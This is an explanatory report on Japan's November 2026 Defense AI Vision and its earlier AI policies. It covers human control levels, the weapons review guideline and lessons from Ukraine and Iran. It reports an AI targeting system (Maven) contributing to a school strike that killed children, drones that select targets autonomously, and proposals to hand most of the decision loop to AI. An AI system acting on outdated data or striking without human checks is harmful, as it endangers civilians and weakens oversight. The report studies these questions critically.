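# Japan's Defense AI Vision of November 2026 and the role it gives to humans

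## What the ministry announced, and the background

The "Defense AI Vision" (the Vision) is a policy document on how Japan's Defence Ministry and the country's armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), are to use artificial intelligence (AI). The ministry, under Defence Minister Koizumi Shinjiro, published it on 27 November 2026 to replace its first AI policy, of July 2024. In it, the ministry commits to using AI much more widely and states that humans keep command and responsibility. The Vision is neither a law nor a budget. Japan's parliament, the Diet, did not vote on it, and no company won a contract through it. The fullest press account, 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026), reports that the ministry left all sums and delivery dates to a later execution plan.

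The Vision is intended for internal use. *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported Koizumi's plan for guidelines that ministry staff and SDF personnel would use. Officials use a policy of this kind to learn how to plan and what to watch for. Citizens and suppliers cannot enforce it in court, and the ministry can rewrite it at any time. The 2024 policy lasted 28 months. *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (The Straits Times, 2026), carrying a report from the Kyodo news agency, describes the Vision as a revision of that policy.

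### Who is who

The Defence Ministry (防衛省) administers the Self-Defence Forces (SDF). It drafts their budget, buys their equipment and employs their civilian staff. The SDF are the uniformed ground, maritime and air services. The prime minister holds supreme command, and the defence minister directs the forces under the prime minister's authority. The constitution requires both to be civilians.

For a long time, each service ran its own operations, and the chief of the Joint Staff had to both advise the minister and oversee joint operations. In March 2025 the government therefore set up the Joint Operations Command, which puts one commander in charge of operations that involve several services. The ministry's annual white paper, 防衛省's *令和7年版防衛白書* (2025), opens with a feature explaining joint operations to the public. The command matters for AI because it receives information from all the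 services. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, 防衛省's *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026), the ministry asks for a system to support the command's decisions.

The Diet votes on the defence budget every year and passes the laws that fix the structure of the forces, and the prime minister needs its approval to send the SDF into combat in defence of the country. According to the transcript of a press conference on 28 July 2026, 防衛省's *防衛大臣記者会見* (2026), the Diet approved a record defence budget of more than 9 trillion yen in the session that had just ended. It also passed every bill the ministry had submitted, including one that turns the air service into an aerospace force. Koizumi said he had spent about 200 hours in the Diet and received notice of nearly 800 questions. Legislators can therefore refuse to fund a project that grows out of the Vision, or question the minister about it, but they have no vote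 on the Vision's wording.

### The documents above the Vision

The ministry's Vision is subordinate to three security documents that the National Security Council and the Cabinet adopted on 16 December 2022. The National Security Strategy covers diplomacy, defence and economic security, and looks about ten years ahead. The National Defense Strategy builds on it by setting defence aims and ways to reach them. The Defense Buildup Program lists quantities of equipment and a spending total, set in 2022 at about 43 trillion yen over five years. None is a statute, and a later Cabinet can replace them with a new decision, but in practice they guide what the ministry asks the Diet for each year.

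防衛省 (2024) pointed out in its 2024 policy that the defence strategy and the buildup program already provided for AI in unmanned assets, in command and control, and in technology that supports decisions. "Unmanned assets" is the ministry's term for drones and for uncrewed vehicles on land, on water and under water. Command and control is the process by which commanders learn the situation, decide and direct their forces.

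On 24 October 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae told her government to start revising all three documents and to bring forward the target of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence, as Koizumi told his officials the same day in 防衛省's *防衛力変革推進本部会議における大臣冒頭発言*. The revision is due by the end of 2026, about a month after the ministry published the Vision, which ranks below the three documents. According to 日本時事新聞's *自民、安保三文書の改定へ党内議論を開始* (2026), the governing Liberal Democratic Party opened its internal discussion only on 11 November, a day after working-level talks with its partner, the Japan Innovation Party. For fiscal 2027, the ministry requested about 9 trillion yen for the existing program and listed the items that depend on the revision without amounts.

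Japan also has a civilian AI law, which the Diet passed in May 2025 to promote AI research and use. The law carries no fines and requires the government to maintain an AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet first adopted in December 2025. Neither sets rules for weapons, and their connection to the Vision seems loose, since 日本時事新聞 reports only that the ministry undertakes to take the Basic Plan and the relevant laws into account. The hard limits on weapons that use AI come chiefly from the constitution, the statute that governs the SDF, and international humanitarian law, which regulates conduct in war and includes the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

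### What the SDF may do

In Article 9 of the 1947 constitution, the Japanese people renounce war, and the threat or use of force, as a means of settling international disputes. The article also rules out land, sea and air forces. Successive governments have read it as allowing self-defence and forces no larger than self-defence requires, which is why Japan has "self-defense forces" and officially no military. This reading is the basis of the "exclusively defence-oriented policy", under which Japan uses force only after an armed attack has occurred, uses the minimum needed to repel it, and limits its armament to the minimum needed for self-defence.

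Governments have stretched the policy twice in the past dozen years or so. Since 2015 the law has allowed the SDF to fight when an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival. In the 2022 documents, the government added "counterstrike", meaning attacks on targets such as missile bases in the territory of a country that has attacked. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the Ministry of Defense describes long-range missiles as a way to stop an invading fleet early and far out, and to hit back at the attacker's country. It also describes unmanned assets as a way to hit back.

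Japan still may not strike first, but the government has long held that an attack begins when the enemy starts to carry it out, which can be before the first missile lands. Somebody therefore has to judge, quickly and on incomplete information, whether an attack has begun, and AI could inform or distort that judgement. Daimon Mikishi, a legislator of the Japanese Communist Party, has raised a similar objection. He argues that a military AI system bought by the government would not itself be subject to the exclusively defence-oriented policy, and that it brings a danger of pre-emptive attack. His criticism appears in a report by Chinese state television, 央视新闻's *“温水煮青蛙” 日本渐进式布局军用AI暗藏多重风险* (2026), which is hostile to Japan's defence plans throughout and paraphrases his view in one sentence.

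The objection still has some merit. The policy binds the people who give orders, but a program that ranks threats contains no such rule unless someone builds it in. The policy holds with any software if commanders examine the evidence themselves, but it is a weaker restraint than its wording suggests if they mostly accept what the screen shows, a tendency specialists call automation bias. How serious Daimon's warning is therefore depends on what the AI does and at what point a human is involved.

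### One unknown ship

If a coastal radar picks up a ship that answers no radio calls and transmits no identification, the operators have a track, a series of positions with a speed and a heading. In peacetime, the Japan Coast Guard is primarily responsible for dealing with such a ship. The SDF take police action at sea only if the defence minister, with the prime minister's approval, orders a maritime security operation. The government first did this in March 1999, against two suspicious ships off the Noto Peninsula.

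A decision-support system is software that sorts information and offers options to a human who decides. Here it would lay the radar track over satellite images, intercepted radio signals and public shipping data, and might show that the ship has doubled back twice during the night. It might then list options such as continuing to watch, sending a patrol aircraft or calling the coast guard. The officer on duty chooses one of them or does something else. A weapon that acts by itself sends the result of the same analysis straight to a launcher, without a human choosing what to do.

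The two can be closer than this suggests. The ministry's budget request describes the planned AI system for joint operations as one that combines data quickly, helps to select targets and displays the current situation. Such a system doesn't fire weapons, but it affects which ships a commander looks at and which the commander never sees. If a ship is wrongly marked as hostile at this stage, the error remains until a person notices it.

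Three kinds of AI come up repeatedly in the ministry's plans, and each would do something different about the ship.

Generative AI produces text, images or computer code on request. 小島 (2026), in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, lists drafting, translation, searching for information and answering enquiries among the office tasks for which the ministry will consider using it. On the night of the unknown ship, it could write up the watch log or translate a radio exchange, but any mistake would remain in the text until someone read it.

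An AI agent carries out a series of steps across connected systems, within the authority people have given it. An agent told to identify the ship could search shipping registers, request a new satellite image, compare it with older ones and update the map at headquarters, without asking permission at each step. This saves time, but it also lets mistakes spread before anyone has checked them. If the agent picks the wrong ship from the register, for example, everyone's map will show the wrong name.

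"Physical AI" handles perception and movement in robots and vehicles. An uncrewed boat could steer out to the ship, avoid the fishing fleet and keep its camera on the hull. On land, the Japanese government has been looking at humanoid robots for guarding bases and moving supplies, CCTV News (央视新闻) reports. A mistake by physical AI can cause a collision or injure someone. The kinds of AI can also be combined, for example if an agent at headquarters sends out the boat.

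### How much say a human has

None of these labels shows how much control humans have. An agent may need permission for every action or for none, and an uncrewed boat may be a camera platform or a weapon. Human control is described on a separate scale, often as a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The table applies this scale to the same ship, assuming that a war has started and the uncrewed boat carries missiles.

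| Level of control | What the human does | What happens with the ship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human approves each action ("in the loop") | Gives or refuses consent before every shot | The software marks the ship as hostile and proposes an attack; the boat holds fire until an officer agrees |
| Human supervises and can stop it ("on the loop") | Sets the conditions, watches, and steps in if something looks wrong | The boat fires once the ship meets the conditions, unless an officer calls it off in time |
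| No human involvement ("out of the loop") | Nothing after launch | The boat searches, picks out the ship and attacks, and nobody can intervene |

Weapons that fit the middle row are already in use. Many Maritime SDF ships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for last-second defence against missiles. In its automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at an incoming missile without waiting for an order, though the crew can switch it off. Navies accept this because a missile leaves too little time for a human to approve each burst, and because few things that fly at a ship that fast are harmless. Automatic fire is much harder to justify against an unidentified ship, which may be a fishing boat with a broken transmitter and moves slowly enough that there is time to check.

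Real systems also move between rows. An officer who has to approve two hundred proposals in an hour is formally in the loop but may simply be agreeing to all of them. An officer who supervises the boat by radio loses the power to stop it when the enemy jams the link. The boat then turns for home, holds its fire or carries on, depending on what its designers chose beforehand. If it carries on, it has moved to the bottom row without anyone deciding that it should.

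The scale therefore fits single functions better than whole machines. The same boat can navigate with nobody watching, follow the ship under supervision and still need an officer's consent to fire. The Japanese government uses "fully autonomous lethal weapon" to mean one that operates without any human involvement, which is the bottom row of the table applied to the use of deadly force.

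## 2024 and 2025: the first AI policy and the rules for developing AI-equipped weapons

Before the Vision, the Defence Ministry had written two documents on AI. The 2024 policy covered uses from paperwork to targeting in general terms. The 2025 guideline is narrower and sets out checks for projects that put AI into weapons and other equipment.

### Why the ministry wanted a policy

By 2024 the ministry was already using or developing AI for translation, cyber security, target identification, maintenance and unmanned assets. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network in Seoul, Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026) traces these efforts to the mid-2010s, though budgets stayed modest until the 2020s. The projects had no common direction. In the 2024 policy the ministry said it wanted to make them consistent and let the three services share data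 and specialists. It also wanted to explain its use of AI to the public and to foreign defence ministries, and to help companies and research institutes know what to expect.

The ministry took its main reasons for using AI from the National Defense Strategy of 2022. Ways of fighting are changing, and Japan's population is shrinking and ageing, so the SDF have to get more out of fewer people. The ministry also cited AI work in the United States and China. The United States was studying AI for command and control, for instance in the ASTARTE programme, which combines data from many systems to give commanders a picture of the airspace. China, which speaks of making its forces "intelligentised", was reportedly strengthening its unmanned assets with AI.

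Hinata-Yamaguchi points out that the SDF are short of people partly because few young Japanese want to join, and that AI systems need software specialists, whom Japan also lacks. AI may therefore save labour in a supply depot but create harder-to-fill vacancies in a computing unit.

Kihara Minoru, then defence minister, announced the policy on 2 July 2024 together with a strategy for recruiting and training cyber specialists. In Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Tuesday, July 2, 2024* (2024), he spoke of cyberattacks, AI that supports commanders' decisions, and the falling birth rate. He presented AI and cyber technology as possible answers to these problems, and hoped the two documents would bring the ministry closer to private companies and foreign partners. He did not mention autonomous weapons or human control in the announcement.

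Japan published its first defence AI policy several years after the United States, Britain and France published theirs. *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted this delay but expected the policy to speed up existing projects and create momentum.

### First a problem, then the AI

The central rule of the 2024 policy is that people must identify a problem before asking whether AI would help with it. The ministry based this rule on how machine learning works. A model finds regularities in data and applies them to a task to produce the answer that seems right, but it cannot survey a commander's whole situation and detect what has gone wrong. The ministry also warned its staff against adopting AI for its own sake.

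By this reasoning a task suits AI if it meets four conditions:

- A human has identified the problem.
- There is a right answer, or at least one that looks right.
- AI can do what the problem requires, such as sorting things into classes, spotting anomalies, predicting quantities, handling language or choosing the best action.
- There are enough good data to learn from, although a system that learns by trial and error does not always need them.

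Telling a tanker from a destroyer in a photograph passes the test easily, but judging whether a foreign fleet has left port for an exercise or an attack does not, because the right answer may become clear only afterwards and there are few past cases to learn from.

The ministry then named seven areas in which it would concentrate its efforts:

- **Detecting and identifying targets.** Radar tracks, satellite images and aerial photographs have multiplied beyond what people can search by hand. AI would do the first sorting, partly on computers placed next to the sensors.
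- **Collecting and analysing intelligence.** AI would gather and assess material from the internet, social media, radio signals and images.
- **Command and control.** AI would work out possible courses of action from the analysed information, offer them to the commander in time, and improve targeting.
- **Logistics.** AI would use supply records and data on broken parts to forecast demand and repairs, and would help to plan transport.
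- **Unmanned assets.** AI would steer drones and other uncrewed vehicles and choose their actions, so that they could operate more independently and alongside crewed equipment.
- **Cyber security.** AI would look for unusual behaviour on networks. The ministry also wanted to protect its own models and training data from attack.
- **Office work.** AI would take over routine paperwork and free staff for work that needs creativity, an understanding of people's feelings, or complex judgement.

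Command and control fits the four conditions worst. A battle plan rarely has one right answer, and the SDF have never fought a war, so they have no wartime data of their own to train a model on. For operations by large forces, the ministry suggested producing data in simulations. That could work, but the model would also learn any mistaken assumptions the simulation's designers made about the enemy.

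The ministry encouraged its staff to try AI outside the seven areas as well. It set one general condition, based on the Japanese government's 2019 civilian AI principles, that AI supports human judgement and humans must stay involved. It did not specify how closely humans must be involved or at what point. In 2024 this condition was a caution attached to the list of uses, whereas the Vision makes human judgement and responsibility the first of its five principles.

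### What the ministry thought AI does badly

The policy acknowledges several weaknesses of AI. The ministry wrote that AI has little to offer in unprecedented situations because it learns from the past. Accuracy also drops when the data in use differ from the training data, a problem engineers call domain shift. For example, a model trained to recognise ships from summer photographs may do badly in winter. The ministry also listed ordinary errors, bias from unbalanced training data, and misuse. In a footnote on training, it noted that AI can make false statements, so a person has to make the final judgement.

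The ministry took its remedies from the AI Guidelines for Business, a non-binding civilian document that two other ministries had issued in April 2024. These included principles such as safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability, and a warning about automation bias. The ministry acknowledged that not all guidelines for business suit a military organisation, but it gave no example of one that doesn't, so the staff of a weapons project had to guess which ones applied.

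### Data, staff and partners

The ministry was even blunter about data. It quoted the Digital Agency's criticism that the Japanese government lacks a culture of taking data seriously, and wrote that the Defence Ministry was no exception. It had begun building facilities for training AI only in fiscal 2023. Each service had its own information systems, so other services might not be able to find or read its useful radar records.

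The ministry planned to catalogue its data, agree on common formats and move the services' systems into a shared cloud as each came up for replacement. It also wanted clear rules on who may see which data, and a routine in which units collect new data, and specialists analyse them, retrain the model and send it back to the units. Military data for training models are scarcer than civilian data, so the ministry proposed research into methods that need fewer examples, and exercises held mainly to collect data.

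The policy divides staff into people who only use AI, people who build and maintain it, and project leaders. Each group gets its own courses, which range from introductory lessons to Python programming. The ministry has also paid outside advisers since fiscal 2020 and hired analysts from the private sector since fiscal 2021. In a review of its spending, it put the fiscal 2025 budget for outside advice and AI training at about 118 million yen. That figure excludes AI in equipment, but it is small for an organisation that wants all its personnel to understand the technology.

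The ministry also wanted closer ties with universities, hoping they would help with research, courses and advice. Hinata-Yamaguchi writes that Japanese academics have long been reluctant to work with the defence establishment, which he attributes to the pacifist constitution, fear of militarism and a belief that defence work brings burdensome rules. The ministry planned to exchange examples of military AI with other countries and, where interests matched, to work on research together. It also planned to introduce generative AI, keeping the risks as low as possible and letting staff learn by using it.

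The ministry repeated that Japan did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. It promised to check that AI-equipped systems comply with the law, both when it develops them and when it brings them into service, and to issue a separate guideline for research and development.

### What the 2025 guideline covers

Nakatani Gen, by then defence minister, announced the guideline on 6 June 2025. According to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025), he said it was meant to manage risk across the ministry's research and development and to let companies know in advance what the ministry would expect of them. He hoped this advance notice would lead to more AI in equipment.

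The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) covers a system from its first concept to the end of its development. It applies mainly to projects that build prototypes. The ministry expects the people who run these projects to comply, but the guideline is an internal rule without the force of law.

The guideline, like the 2024 policy, uses "AI" to mean software that learns from data. It doesn't cover weapons that follow rules written by engineers, however automatic they are. A gun like the Phalanx would need no review if it works by fixed rules, while a new camera that has learned to recognise missiles might. The ministry's reason is that machine learning has its own problems, such as bias and opaque reasoning.

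The process has three steps. Suppose the ministry wants a long-range drone that photographs ships and labels each one as a warship, a tanker, a ferry or a fishing boat.

### Sorting by risk

The project's staff must first establish whether the AI's output affects any function that can destroy something. If the drone only sends labelled photographs to a headquarters that monitors shipping, the output has no such effect, and the project counts as low-risk. The office in charge then does its own assessment by going through the guideline's technical questions at its ordinary progress meetings, and no separate panel checks the answers.

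If the drone carries two small missiles and the label determines which ship they can attack, the project has to go through a legal and policy review. The project is classified as "high-risk" only if it passes.

In a third version, which is harder to classify, the drone is unarmed but passes its labels to a coastal missile battery, whose crew uses them to choose targets. The classification then depends on whether the battery is part of the system. The ministry's provisional English translation refers to destructive functions in the system "in which the equipment is included", which suggests that it is. The Japanese original has only "within the system", which someone could read as the drone alone. On that narrower reading, software that picks targets for separate weapons could be classified as low-risk and avoid both reviews. The wider reading seems closer to the guideline's purpose, but the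 ministry gives no test for deciding where a system ends.

### The legal and policy check

This review takes place before the project starts, so the reviewers judge a concept on paper. A body that makes overall decisions about AI-equipped systems questions the project office, and its reviewers include legal experts and the responsible legal offices. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), a set of slides by Japan's Ministry of Defense for readers abroad, describes a review in which everyone belongs to the government.

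The first group of questions concerns law. Can the weapon distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian property, and attack only military targets? Does the concept include ways to avoid unnecessary suffering and to prevent attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain? Can users take precautions from the choice of a target through the attack? Does any other rule of international or Japanese law prohibit all use of the weapon?

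The reviewers then ask two policy questions, whether the concept allows for an appropriate level of human judgement within a responsible chain of command and whether the project would produce a fully autonomous lethal weapon. These questions follow Japan's position in United Nations talks, and the ministry says it may revise the requirement if those talks produce new ideas.

Suppose that, in the first concept for the armed drone, it flies to an area, looks for warships and attacks whatever it has labelled as one, even if the enemy has jammed its radio. Nobody can intervene after launch, so the concept fails and the ministry cancels the project. This is the only point in the guideline at which failure leads to cancellation.

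The office could return with a different concept, in which the drone sends a photograph and a proposed target, an officer decides whether to attack, and the drone flies home if it loses contact. This would probably pass. A drone that attacks unless an officer objects within thirty seconds is less certain to pass. A human is involved, but the guideline does not define "appropriate", and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether thirty seconds is enough.

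### The technical check

The drone is now a high-risk system. Ministry and SDF personnel with expertise in AI review it at several milestones, such as before the project starts, before they approve the design, before tests begin and before operational use. They consult outside experts if they think it necessary. They check whether the prototype can perform as promised on paper. The table lists the seven requirements, with an example of what each could mean for the armed drone.

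| Requirement | What the reviewers ask | What it could mean for the drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human responsibility | Can the operator step in at the right time, and does the design define each side's role? | Only the officer can release a missile, and written instructions state what the officer must check |
| Operator's understanding | Can operators learn how the system behaves, avoid relying on it too much and get faults corrected? | The screen shows how uncertain a label is, and the officer has to open the photograph before deciding |
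| Fairness | Has the project set requirements for the data and kept bias within acceptable limits? | The training photographs include fishing boats and ferries from many countries |
| Verifiability and transparency | Can someone check the data, methods and algorithms later, and who answers for them? | The manufacturer keeps records of the training and names a responsible person |
| Reliability and validity | Does the project test with several measures, realistic data and attention to security? | Tests take place at night, in fog and in winter seas, and include attempts to deceive the camera |
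| Safety | Is there a mechanism that makes malfunctions and serious accidents less likely? | The drone breaks off an attack if a sensor fails |
| Law | Are there measures to keep actual use within the law and internal rules? | The software refuses targets outside the area that the commander has set |

The ministry lists tools that can help with these questions, most of them from a collection published by the US Department of Defense. One is a nine-question test of how much people trust an autonomous system. Another detects when incoming data start to differ from the training data, which would be useful for the drone in January. Project staff do not have to use the tools.

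The guideline sets no maximum error rate and has no rule that a failed technical review ends a project. If a drone mistakes every fifth fishing boat for a patrol vessel in fog, the reviewers must decide for themselves whether that is acceptable. Presumably the engineers would improve the model before the next milestone. The ministry left the detailed procedures to separate rules, so how strict the reviews are depends on those rules and on the people who apply them.

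If the improved drone does well, the ministry recommends lending prototypes to the units that will use them and improving the design after each trial. The unit takes over once the remaining risk is low enough for it to handle. The advice to try prototypes with units may be the most useful in the guideline, because crews who fly the drone in bad weather will find faults that a panel in Tokyo did not foresee.

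### Gaps and criticism

The Japan Times pointed to two weaknesses. Ministry officials do the screening, so its objectivity is open to doubt, and the reviewers depend on what companies disclose about AI data that the companies regard as intellectual property. Both objections seem fair. A defence ministry cannot share secret weapon designs freely, but it could give a few outside lawyers security clearance, and the slides show no outside lawyers. The technical questions are of little use if the manufacturer withholds the training data. The ministry could demand access in its contracts, but the guideline does not require it to.

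The guideline's limited scope may matter more. Its three steps apply only to Japanese development projects, so they do not cover a finished drone bought from a foreign manufacturer. The ministry's general promise to check the legality of new AI-equipped systems still applies to the drone, as does international humanitarian law. But the guideline sets no questions, reviewers or mandatory review point for such a purchase.

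A similar problem arises with software already in service, because the last technical milestone comes before operational use, yet the 2024 policy calls for regular retraining. After a year of updates, the model in the drone may behave quite differently from the version that passed. Japan has endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI that covers a system's whole life and calls for monitoring systems that continue to learn. The guideline covers only the period before service, and in 2024 the ministry said it was still considering measures for the rest of a system's life.

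The ministry also makes an exception for projects that had already begun by June 2025, and decides case by case how to treat them. This exception is substantial, since three of the four examples of AI-equipped development in the ministry's slides started before the guideline existed. These are AI for drones (fiscal 2022 to 2027), an uncrewed combat-support vessel (2024 to 2030) and a long-endurance underwater vehicle (2019 to 2024), whose schedule had already ended. Only the fourth, a system of uncrewed ground vehicles (2025 to 2027), some of which would destroy enemy vehicles, might have been early enough for a full review from the start.

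Hinata-Yamaguchi sees three purposes in the guideline: to show that Japan uses AI ethically, to attract academic and industrial partners, and to convince allies that Japan can protect sensitive information. The first two match the ministry's own account. The third seems less well supported, because security is only one of many questions in the technical review. He also finds considerable emphasis on keeping a human in or on the loop, but the ministry instead refers to "an appropriate level of human judgment", which is a weaker commitment.

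His larger point is that rules have advanced faster than equipment. Most of the progress by March 2026 had been in institutions and procedures, he writes, while the SDF were still finding out what works. He expects four things to slow them down:

- AI needs data centres and electricity, and Japan already struggles to secure its energy supply.
- The more the SDF depend on AI, the more data and networks they have to defend, and their cyber defences are still immature.
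- Specialists are scarce.
- The offices in charge are small, and the bureaucracy around them is cautious and often resists change.

He is also less reassured than the ministry by the promise that AI will only assist. An AI system that watches the seas around Japan might not distinguish a show of force from a real attack, and even a system that only advises speeds up decisions. In a region where intimidation is common, these problems could make armed conflict more likely. The guideline has no question about escalation. Its reviewers examine one weapon at a time, whereas the danger he describes comes from how several countries' systems react to each other.

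The ministry called the guideline a "living document" and said it would update it as needed, but it does not appear to have published a second version. The English summary of September 2025 still describes the first. A factsheet from the government's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI, 2025) lists the guideline without mentioning a revision, although the same list includes a handbook revised in December 2025. Meanwhile, the two ministries responsible for the civilian AI Guidelines for Business, from which the 2024 policy took its principles on risk, issued version 1.2 in March 2026.

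## January to mid-November 2026: why the ministry rewrote its policy

Less than two years after the 2024 policy, the ministry began arguing that war had changed faster than its plans. It cited Ukraine first and later Iran, and also warned that the SDF would shrink. The ministry made both arguments mainly for the revision of the three security documents, but they also explain why it wanted a new AI policy.

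### Lessons from Ukraine

Koizumi chairs a group of senior officials and service chiefs that prepares the ministry's part of the revision. The group had met five times by early March. The ministry's paper of 10 March summarises its lessons from the war in Ukraine. Cheap drones now do much of the fighting, and Russia mixes them with missiles in attacks large enough to exhaust air defences. The ministry also drew lessons about cyberattacks, satellites, weapons stocks and help from allies.

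The ministry drew its lesson about AI largely from Delta, a Ukrainian system that collects reports from soldiers, drones and satellites. AI processes the reports, and everyone sees the results on a shared map. When a soldier marks a target on the map, the system works out which weapon to use against it. In a companion paper on the direction of reform, the ministry noted that Ukraine had reportedly gathered two million hours of drone footage by the end of 2024, which would take one person about 228 years to watch nonstop.

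The ministry called its own version of this "data-centric" fighting. AI would combine data from all the services, predict what might happen, and propose which forces to use, when and how. Units in the field would see the same information as headquarters, and if the enemy cut the network, they would carry on with AI running on their own computers.

Alongside Delta, the ministry described Ukrainian drones that had learned the weak points of enemy aircraft and then autonomously selected which aircraft to attack and where to hit them. It presented both as examples of faster decisions. A soldier picks the target when using Delta, while the drones select it autonomously, and the paper doesn't discuss this difference.

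### What the technology board advised

In April the Defense Science and Technology Board, which advises the ministry, published two reports on AI. Neither is official policy, as the board stated on the cover of each.

In its report on command support and unmanned assets, the board compared Japan with the United States, where units were already trying out command software from Anduril and Palantir. Japan's Joint Staff had begun developing its own software with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in fiscal 2024, but the services would test it only after it entered operation at the end of fiscal 2026. The board therefore saw a lack of practical experience as Japan's main weakness.

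The board reached a similar conclusion about drones. Japanese companies can already make small drones that navigate by themselves, but they lack the factories to produce them in large numbers. Japan is further behind on uncrewed aircraft that accompany fighter jets. It is still studying these aircraft, which the United States has already flown. The board also recommended revising the 2025 guideline as the SDF gain experience with AI.

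The board's second report describes AI's progress from answering questions to reasoning about problems and, with AI agents, to carrying out tasks. The board applied this to the "OODA loop", a model of decision-making developed by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. The model has four steps, which are to observe, orient, decide and act. With the unknown ship, the officers see the radar track, work out what it probably is, choose a response and send an aircraft. They then start the loop again by watching how the ship reacts. Boyd thought that the side that completes the loop faster gains the initiative.

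The board expected AI to take over more and more of this loop. At the top of government, AI would simulate and propose strategic options while humans concentrated on approving and controlling them. Uncrewed swarms would judge and act by themselves, and people in crewed units would handle exceptions and final decisions. The board advised the ministry to prioritize investment in AI for the whole loop.

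This goes further than the 2024 policy, which said that AI supports human judgement. An official who approves a plan has less influence than one who helped draw it up. The board did not explain how officials could examine a proposal properly while keeping up with a faster loop.

### From advice to official priority

In May, Koizumi said the government would write the use of AI into the three security documents. On 3 August, the ministry published a review of its current strategy and admitted that its use of AI was still developing and needed drastic strengthening. It feared that opponents would make faster and more accurate decisions than the SDF, and that a gap would open between Japan and the United States. To show what AI could do, it quoted a US official's testimony that Maven, an American military AI programme, had cut the time from finding a target to attacking it from hours to minutes.

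The Cabinet approved the annual white paper the next day. Robson and Kusumoto (2026) reported in *Stars and Stripes* that it had a new chapter on personnel, a new section on arms production, and more attention to AI in battlefield decisions. Another new chapter covers the "new ways of fighting". Koizumi wrote in his foreword that other countries were hurrying to adapt to these methods and prepare for long wars (also in the ministry's Chinese-language digest, 防卫省, *2026 日本的防卫*, 2026). By the end of August, the ministry had put AI first among the nine priorities in its budget request.

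### The analysis of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The opening campaign lasted about 40 days until a ceasefire, according to a research paper by Watanabe Akira of the Air SDF. The conflict was still going on when the Defence Ministry presented its analysis of the war at an internal meeting on 31 August. Koizumi told the meeting that the ministry had to go beyond analysis and apply what it learned. The ministry published the analysis on 4 September. The Chinese news site Huanqiu, citing the Japanese newspaper *Mainichi*, described it as Japan's first official study of the war.

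The ministry examined how each side fought and concluded that US forces used AI to choose targets and the means of attacking them, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*. This made their decisions faster and their operations much more efficient. Iran responded with large numbers of drones and by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Middle East's oil passes. The ministry concluded that combining many drones with AI had become an established way of fighting.

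The ministry also studied why Iran could hold out against much stronger opponents. Iran has a large territory and sits beside a strait that other countries depend on, so it could inflict heavy losses while losing relatively little itself. The ministry wanted to look for ways Japan, surrounded by sea, could make similar use of its geography. It also noted that the United States had used up missiles that would take years to replace, so Japan should hold larger stocks in peacetime and be able to expand production quickly in an emergency.

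The main conclusion about AI was that the SDF must not make decisions more slowly than US forces. Speed matters as much for working with an ally as for beating an enemy. If American officers identify a target in minutes and their Japanese counterparts need an hour, Japanese units either join late or act on an American assessment that nobody in Japan has checked. Faster Japanese analysis could therefore protect independent judgement, but only if Japanese officers use the time saved for checking.

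The ministry had already expressed the same fear in its August review, so the war seems mainly to have confirmed an existing view. The government planned to reflect the conclusion in the three security documents.

### Does faster mean better?

The scale of the American campaign is the strongest evidence for speed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and command software. After a month the total was 13,000. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the strait. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

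The ministry's own analysis supports the same conclusion, since the side with faster decisions had failed to end the war and the weaker side had found a way to resist. *The Case for Underground Defense*, from the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank, argues that Japan has relied too much on lessons from a superior force fighting abroad and should study how an outgunned country defends itself. The two approaches can coexist, but faster targeting competes for money with shelters, decoys and spare missiles.

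The war also showed how a fast system can repeat an old mistake. On the first day, a US strike destroyed a primary school in Minab. CCTV News put the death toll at 175 or more, most of them children. It cited press reports that the building had been separated from a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base ten years earlier, but that US databases were out of date and Maven still treated it as a target. A Japanese security-news site, summarising the Pentagon's internal inquiry and Bloomberg's reporting, also pointed to overreliance on Maven, shortened reviews and cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

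Jiji's account of the Japanese analysis mentions efficiency gains but no such errors. These errors matter for Japan because the SDF would use similar methods near crowded shipping lanes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI can speed up attacks, but argues that analysts must know when to question its recommendations, which takes training and time.

Speed is easier to justify when defending against incoming missiles and drones, as the Phalanx does, than when launching a counterstrike, which first requires a political and legal judgement.

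### How many people will be missing?

The ministry's second argument is that Japan will have to maintain its defences with fewer people. In a speech in Tokyo on 23 October, reported by the Chinese news site Guancha, Koizumi said the SDF would lose about 40,000 people by 2035 and about 90,000 by 2045. His figures match those in the ministry's August review and its paper of 10 March, which both count from fiscal 2024.

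| | Fiscal 2024 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People aged 18 to 32, the recruitment pool | 17.3 million | 15.5 million | 12.8 million |
| SDF members | about 220,000 | about 180,000 | about 130,000 |
| SDF members compared with fiscal 2024 | – | about 40,000 fewer | about 90,000 fewer |

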